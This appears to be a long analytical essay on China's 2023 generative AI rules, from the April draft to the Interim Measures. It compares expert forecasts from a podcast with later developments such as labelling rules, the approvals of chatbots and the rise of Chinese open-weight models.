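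She connected the hidden marks to a general principle of Chinese internet regulation that everything online should be traceable to a responsible party. People must show identification to get a phone number, and they need that number to register on websites. Even a connected car must carry a chip registered to its owner. Text is much harder to trace because it has no equivalent of a SIM card that can be registered to someone.

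Daum compared this system to surveillance cameras, which create a record that officials can consult when something goes wrong. Users may still appear to one another under an alias, as long as the platform can link it to a real name. Schaefer distinguished between two ideas of privacy, though she admitted this was a "wild oversimplification". European law protects a person's data from companies, criminals and the government. In China the government presents itself as the protector, and it has every reason to enforce the rules against companies. She thought Western readers were wrong to dismiss these protections as fake just because the same document also imposed censorship.

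The draft contained both sides of her distinction. Article 11 barred providers from profiling users based on what they typed and from sharing their input with others, unless other laws allowed it. Article 9 required users to give their real identity.

### Accurate and objective training data

Schaefer thought the fourth item in Article 7 was the most important requirement. It said that a provider had to be able to ensure the "veracity, accuracy, objectivity, and diversity" of its training data. Article 4 separately required the *output* to be true and accurate. The two are easy to confuse in the podcast because Kuo began reading out Article 4 just before Schaefer summarised Article 7.

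She argued that OpenAI had, roughly speaking, trained its model on the internet, which is full of false, fake or biased material. A company that must guarantee accurate and objective data therefore cannot train on the internet as a whole, as OpenAI did. Some Chinese developers said they had trained their models in much the same way as ChatGPT, and she wondered what data they had used. According to ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, Baidu had said that it trained Ernie Bot on trillions of web pages, too many for anyone to have checked for accuracy.

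Kuo objected that human feedback had made ChatGPT much better behaved within months, and asked why Chinese companies couldn't do the same with stricter limits. Schaefer replied that it depended on whether regulators would let companies make mistakes in public. The draft did allow for some mistakes, though neither guest mentioned this. Under Article 15, a provider that discovered banned output had to filter it and then had three months to prevent a repeat, for instance by retraining the model. But this would not have made Kuo's proposal workable, because feedback changes how a model answers, not the data it was originally trained on.

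Schaefer also asked who would decide what was accurate or objective, since the law did not define the words. Kuo suggested that the Party would. Daum said it was "not even that simple" and gave the example of a famous artist's picture of a unicorn. The picture is false because unicorns don't exist, but a good digital copy would still reproduce the painting accurately.

The unicorn example shows that data can be accurate only in relation to something, and the draft did not specify what. An official ruling on which facts are true would not help, because everyone already agrees that unicorns do not exist. Novels, correctly quoted lies and old newspapers raise the same difficulty. "Objectivity" and "diversity" are also in tension, since a diverse collection of writing would normally include opinions.

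Daum thought the other conditions in Article 7 were badly drafted too. The ban on data that infringed intellectual property was circular, because lawyers had not yet settled whether training a model on a copyrighted work infringes the copyright. He also asked whether a street photograph would need the consent of everyone in the background. Article 7 let companies use personal information with people's consent or on any other basis allowed by law, though Schaefer had said on the podcast that they needed consent.

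Specialists outside the podcast mostly agreed about the accuracy clause. Sheehan, writing for the Carnegie Endowment (2023), thought the demand for "true and accurate" data and output might be impossible for developers to meet. Toner thought the clause might lead Chinese teams to develop better tools for filtering data, but that they would more likely struggle to assemble datasets large enough to compete.

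Read literally, the clause was unworkable, and Daum and Schaefer both used that word. It could still have been useful to the CAC, because if every large model breaks a rule, officials can choose which company to punish. Article 20 would have let them suspend a service in serious cases. Caroline Meinhardt, another contributor to the DigiChina forum, called the draft's data rules a "powerful lever" for shutting products down. Triolo expected the rules to serve mainly as a deterrent at first. A later draft national standard, translated by CSET, Toner's research centre at Georgetown, gives some idea of what officials want from training data. It treats censoring criticism of the Party as part of data safety.

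### What they expected to happen

It was hard to tell in April 2023 how advanced the Chinese models were. Trivium was still on the waiting list for Ernie Bot. State media had promoted a Fudan University model as China's own ChatGPT, and the Fudan researchers had responded by asking everyone to calm down. Triolo counted more than 20 Chinese companies with ambitions in the field and thought more might join despite the rules and the chip shortage.

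Schaefer predicted that companies would complain to the CAC that the draft was going to "kill" them, and that discussions would follow. The final version, Schaefer thought, would then probably differ from the draft in ways that showed what the companies had complained about. The CAC did soften the accuracy clause, one of the changes Sun and Zeng cover in *China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services*.

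Her third prediction, which depended on the final text, was that companies would probably use generative AI for narrow business purposes in the short to medium term. A car manufacturer, for example, owns its customer data, can anonymise it and can show regulators exactly what the system is for. Kuo noted that Creemers had also predicted task-specific services, though Creemers's main reason was industrial policy. Baidu was already working with makers of cars and household goods, and Creemers remarked that people don't usually ask a toaster for political opinions. Kuo thought it absurd to build an enormous neural network for such small jobs, and Schaefer agreed.

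A stronger argument for her prediction did not come up on the podcast. The draft applied to services offered "to the public", and Luo and her colleague Xuezi Dan told DigiChina it was unclear whether this included services sold to businesses. Future of Privacy Forum's *Unveiling China’s Generative AI Regulation* points out that the earlier rules had no such limit. If business services were exempt, a company could avoid the accuracy clause by selling only to other companies.

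Daum dissented, as "a little bit of a devil's advocate". He expected AI-generated content to keep appearing all over Chinese social media, because people wanted it and the authorities would struggle to keep out foreign and unauthorised tools. He also thought China's speech rules target disturbances more than content itself. Rules from 2013 on online rumours had extended the offence of "picking quarrels" to the internet, but only for speech that disrupted public order or embarrassed the country abroad. He expected officials to step in when AI content caused real trouble, and the threat of this to keep many others cautious.

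The draft was stricter on paper than Daum's forecast, which was about enforcement. Article 4 banned false information whether or not it caused a disturbance. Schaefer was predicting what Chinese companies could legally build, while Daum was predicting what Chinese users would see, including content from tools that no regulator had approved.

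## The final generative AI rules and how the forecasts held up

In July 2023, three months after the draft, the CAC published the final rules as the Interim Measures. It had removed or softened most of what Schaefer and Daum had called unworkable. Qiheng Chen, a technology policy analyst, explained the changes later that month in The China Project's *China sets restrictions on generative AI, but leaves room for innovation*. Chen went on to write about the rules for the Asia Society, a research and cultural institute in New York. The China Project's author page for Chen lists no other article.

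### What changed

Chen thought the revisions encouraged companies to develop AI while letting the Party keep control of information, and grouped them into four categories. First, the final rules have a narrower scope, exempting research and services built for use within an organisation or industry. Second, they leave more room for innovation, partly through a new Article 6 that promotes shared computing power and public training data. Chen considered both useful because US export limits had made advanced chips scarce and there is relatively little Chinese text online. Third, the rules place fewer demands on companies. Fourth, they introduce the idea of regulating AI systems by risk, so that low-risk applications could launch with few formalities.

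Daum had also studied the final text and reached similar conclusions, which Kuo relayed in August in *The state of China's generative AI*, The China Project's Sinica interview with Triolo. Daum's main points were that providers no longer had to guarantee the truth of their output or training data, and that the rules applied only to public-facing services. He also noticed that the list of groups to protect from discrimination had grown.

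The table compares the draft, in the translation by Huang and colleagues, with the final text from the Cyberspace Administration of China.

| | April 2023 draft | Interim Measures |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Developing or using generative AI products to provide services to the public in mainland China | Services to the public in mainland China, with an explicit exemption for organisations that develop or use the technology without offering it to the public |
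| Training data | Providers must be able to ensure that it is true, accurate, objective and diverse | Providers must take effective measures to make it *more* true, accurate, objective and diverse |
| Truth of output | Output must be true and accurate | Effective measures to make output more accurate and reliable |
| After banned output | Filter it, and prevent a repeat within three months by retraining or similar methods | Stop and remove it promptly, fix the problem by retraining or similar methods, and report it to the authorities |
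| Issuing bodies | CAC alone | CAC and six other bodies |

The CAC also dropped the draft's own fines of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan and the clause requiring users to give their real identity. Jia and Wang (2023), in *China's new regulation over Generative AI is less stringent than previously known*, concluded that people could apparently now use these services anonymously. That was too hopeful, because the deep synthesis rules also cover chatbots and still require identity checks.

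### Chen's article against the legal texts

Chen called the words "to the public" an "important addition", but they were already in Article 2 of the draft. Inside Privacy's *China Proposes Draft Measures to Regulate Generative AI* (2023) described the draft in April as covering services "provided to the public in mainland China". The CAC added the exemption and deleted a reference to research and development from Article 2's opening sentence. This answered most of the question that Luo and Dan had raised about services for businesses, so Chen was right about the practical effect. Chen's follow-up paper, Asia Society's *China’s Emerging Approach to Regulating General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence*, describes the change better, as "an explicit clarification".

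The article also wrongly says that the rules were "published on July 10". Officials signed the order that day, but the web page for the Cyberspace Administration of China's *Interim Measures for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service Management* (2023) is time-stamped 15:00 on 13 July. Xinhua's *China moves to support generative AI, regulate applications* (2023) confirms that the text went online that Thursday. The Library of Congress' *China* (2023) also gives 10 July as the date of issue.

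Two other errors made the final rules look milder than they are. Chen wrote that the duty to "prevent fake information" had become a duty to "reduce fake information that is harmful", which merges two separate clauses. The final text calls for more accurate and reliable output, but it still bans services from producing "false and harmful information". Chen also welcomed the freedom to remove banned content by means other than fine-tuning, but the draft had already allowed this with the phrase "such methods as optimization training". The only new relief was the removal of the three-month deadline, and the article did not mention that providers now had to report illegal content to the authorities.

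Chen made the strongest claim about risk, writing that the Interim Measures "formally adopts" a risk-based framework at the national level. Article 3 endorses "classified and tiered supervision" but doesn't sort any systems into classes. The Asia Society paper is more accurate in saying that "no regulation has formally laid out a risk-based framework" and that one can only infer the government's priorities.

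### Why the CAC backed down

Triolo, who had just returned from a trip to China mostly for clients, told Kuo that Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence had pressed the CAC for changes. The companies thought the three-month deadline was "wildly unreasonable" because retraining takes time, and they described the result as "light touch" regulation. So Schaefer had correctly forecast that the final text would show what companies had complained about.

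*China's censors back down on generative AI*, by MERICS, a Berlin research institute on China, supports this account and adds a reason for the CAC to listen. This was one of the first times the agency had regulated a field in which states compete intensely, and US export controls were making it harder for Chinese companies to train models. Its usual approach of putting security first therefore conflicted with the government's ambitions. MERICS counted the final rules among the most heavily amended in the agency's history. The CAC also had signals from senior leaders. Jia and Wang noted that Premier Li Qiang had met leading internet companies the day before publication.

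The timing of the changes is unclear. Public comments closed on 10 May, and the CAC approved the rules at an internal meeting on 23 May, according to the accompanying order. Either the CAC rewrote the draft in those thirteen days, or revision continued while the other six bodies gave their consent.

Chen thought one of these bodies, the Ministry of Science and Technology, could become a counterweight to the CAC and its focus on security. As evidence, Chen pointed out that the science ministry and the National Development and Reform Commission, the economic planning agency, were listed above the industry and police ministries. This is weak evidence, because the State Council normally lists its ministries in that order. The fact that the two bodies signed at all is stronger evidence, because neither had signed the two earlier sets of rules.

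There has been little sign of a counterweight to the CAC since then. The agency approved the first public chatbots, led the work on labelling, and wrote the April 2026 draft rules on digital virtual persons. MLex's *Chinese regulator to escalate oversight of online recommendation algorithms* (2025) reports that the CAC promised closer supervision of the algorithms it first regulated in 2022. Industry pressure and rivalry with the United States explain the softer text well enough without any influence from the science ministry.

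### Light for whom?

Angela Huyue Zhang, a law professor then at the University of Hong Kong, gave the most favourable independent reading of the rules. In *Chinese Regulators Give AI Firms a Helping Hand* (2023), she argued that the government was trying to strengthen the industry and that regulation would help it, at least in the short term. She expected Chinese courts and regulators to be lenient about legal infringements, as they had been with consumer technology, while American companies faced lawsuits and European ones faced new laws. But she also warned, as Chen and Triolo did not, that failing to protect citizens' interests could hurt growth in the long run and that shielding large companies could entrench them.

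Calvet-Bademunt, Mchangama and colleagues (2025) take a much more negative view in a report for the think tank The Future of Free Speech. In its China chapter, the Durham University legal scholar Ge Chen describes the same rules as "preemptive censorship". Developers have to keep politically sensitive material out of both the training data and the answers. Chen bases his argument on the legal texts rather than tests of chatbots, so the chapter shows what developers must do but not how thoroughly they comply.

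These views conflict less than they seem to, because Zhang was asking what the rules meant for companies, while Ge Chen was asking about people who want to say or read something. The CAC dropped the demands that no developer could meet, but it kept the political limits and the draft's principle that a provider is responsible for generated content as its producer. That principle gives companies a strong reason to block too much. The rules give users no right to appeal when a company suspends their account. "Light touch" was a fair description from Tencent's or Baidu's point of view, but Triolo reported it without asking whether users would agree.

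According to the chapter, the rules have a "systemic chilling effect" on innovation as well as expression. The record of Chinese developers since 2023 makes the claim about innovation hard to believe, at least for the technology itself.

### Did rules or chips hold Chinese developers back?

In April 2023, Triolo ranked political alignment ahead of access to chips as the companies' biggest short-term problem. By August he had reversed the order, saying that companies worried more about US export controls than about regulation. The softer rules are enough to explain the change, although his sources were companies with strong reason to complain about the controls to an American consultant.

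He described several ways around the controls. ByteDance had placed a huge order for the A800 and H800, chips Nvidia had modified to stay within the limits. Others could buy restricted chips through front companies, or use Chinese ones such as Huawei's Ascend. Baidu and Alibaba also offered customers Llama, a model the American company Meta had already trained on its own hardware and released. Triolo thought companies could do "a pretty good job" of training large models even without the latest chips.

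He was right. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how many days open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, took to match proprietary models' earlier scores. On 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot was 93 days behind, and Amazon's Ergo was 177. Epoch AI found an average gap of around four months for the best open-weight models since January 2026. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports the same figure from Mozilla for Chinese models, which are also far cheaper to use. A discussion under *How far behind are open models* gives a larger gap for DeepSeek V4-Pro, released in April 2026, of between five and nine months, depending on which American model it is compared with.

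Chinese companies have also overtaken American ones in open-weight models. In the timeline of key releases in *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026), two of the eight from 2023 and 2024 are Chinese, compared with nine of the ten from January 2025 to August 2026.

Neither the rules nor the chip limits crippled Chinese developers, but both may have slowed them down. The first eight approved models reached the public only in August 2023, nine months after ChatGPT. MERICS's *Large language model development in China thrives, but geopolitics may spell trouble* attributes this late start to heavy regulatory requirements. The number of approved models later rose to 117. MERICS also expected the chip controls to keep hurting innovation "at the highest level", and a gap of three or four months is consistent with that. Nobody knows how large that gap would be if Chinese companies could buy any chip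 they wanted.

The softer final rules were probably necessary for the later success of Chinese models, given what the draft had demanded of training data, but legal permission alone does not explain it. Many of the early Chinese models were built on Meta's Llama, and the large companies had money, data and engineers before the CAC drafted the rules. The rules also gave no special exemption to open-weight models, in which Chinese companies came to lead. The Asia Society paper criticised the rules for treating developers who give a model away like those who sell access to it, and Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues found the same gap in October 2025.

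### Public chatbots and business tools

Schaefer had predicted that Chinese companies would use generative AI mainly for narrow business purposes in the short to medium term. In August 2023 Triolo said this was already happening. Huawei was selling its Pangu models for mining, railways and weather forecasting, and often said that the models didn't write poems. Baidu offered models for transport and energy. Triolo expected general chatbots to spread "eventually", once the CAC had worked out how to license them and companies had become better at political alignment.

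The CAC approved chatbots from eight companies, including Baidu and SenseTime, before the end of August, only about two weeks after the rules took effect. Kuo had asked whether Chinese companies would regret neglecting general-purpose tools, but they soon developed general-purpose models such as Kimi, DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen.

Business tools grew alongside the chatbots, so the forecast was half right. The exemption gave companies another reason to build these tools, but it was not the original one. Huawei launched Pangu 3.0 the same month the CAC published the rules, and Triolo himself traced the Chinese emphasis on practical applications to before 2018. Schaefer and Triolo may still have been right about which kind of product earns more, since approvals and benchmark scores don't measure earnings.

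Chen expected the exemption to help foreign companies too, by opening a market among Chinese businesses. That has mostly not happened. According to MERICS, OpenAI blocked Chinese users from connecting their software to its models, and Chinese companies offered discounts to the developers it had cut off. Ge Chen describes a de facto ban on most foreign models. That ban follows from Chinese rules, but OpenAI chose to withdraw, so the exemption could have worked as Chen described without bringing OpenAI any customers.

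### Labels became compulsory

The day before the August podcast, TC260, a Chinese standards committee, released draft guidance on marking AI-generated content. The draft distinguished explicit from implicit marks, which correspond to the visible and hidden marks in the deep synthesis rules. Triolo called the document "really thoughtful" and thought China was arguably well ahead of the United States and the EU in this area.

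The guidance became final later that month, but it was voluntary. In September 2024 the CAC proposed similar binding rules and a mandatory technical standard. The final labelling rules came out in March 2025 and took effect on 1 September 2025, a little over two years after Triolo described the first draft. This is the clearest example of the earlier rules causing a later development, since the deep synthesis rules and the Interim Measures had both required labels.

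The new rules also address a problem Schaefer had raised, which is that a label is lost when text is copied. They require platforms that spread content to check its hidden data for a mark. If the mark is missing but the content looks machine-made, the platform may have to label it anyway. Software cannot always tell whether a person wrote a paragraph, so this will work better for some content than for others. The requirement also fits Daum's forecast that AI-generated material would keep appearing all over Chinese social media whatever the rules said, since platforms would not need to look for unmarked content if every provider labelled its output and nobody removed the labels.

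Triolo also hoped the standard could become a basis for cooperation with Washington and Brussels. No common international standard existed when China issued its rules.

### The AI law

Chen presented the Interim Measures as a "crucial step" towards a national AI law, and expected a first draft in late 2024. The State Council had put such a law on its legislative plan in June 2023, so this was a common expectation. The drafts that circulated came from scholars. Researchers at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences published a model law in 2023, and another group of academics published a proposal in April 2024.

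In October 2025 China still had no stand-alone AI law, according to Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues. On 3 November 2026 the National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency, said that the country would speed up AI legislation, as ifeng (2026) reported in *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'*. This was a promise rather than a draft law, which suggests that the main work still lies ahead. Chen had read the commission's signature on the Interim Measures as a sign of support for innovation. In its 2026 statement, the commission also promised safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems.

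Chen correctly predicted that, in the meantime, China would keep filling gaps with narrow rules and "gradually build out technical standards" to put them into practice. In February 2024, TC260 published security requirements for generative AI services, covering training data, models and the assessments that providers must carry out. The labelling rules followed a year later.
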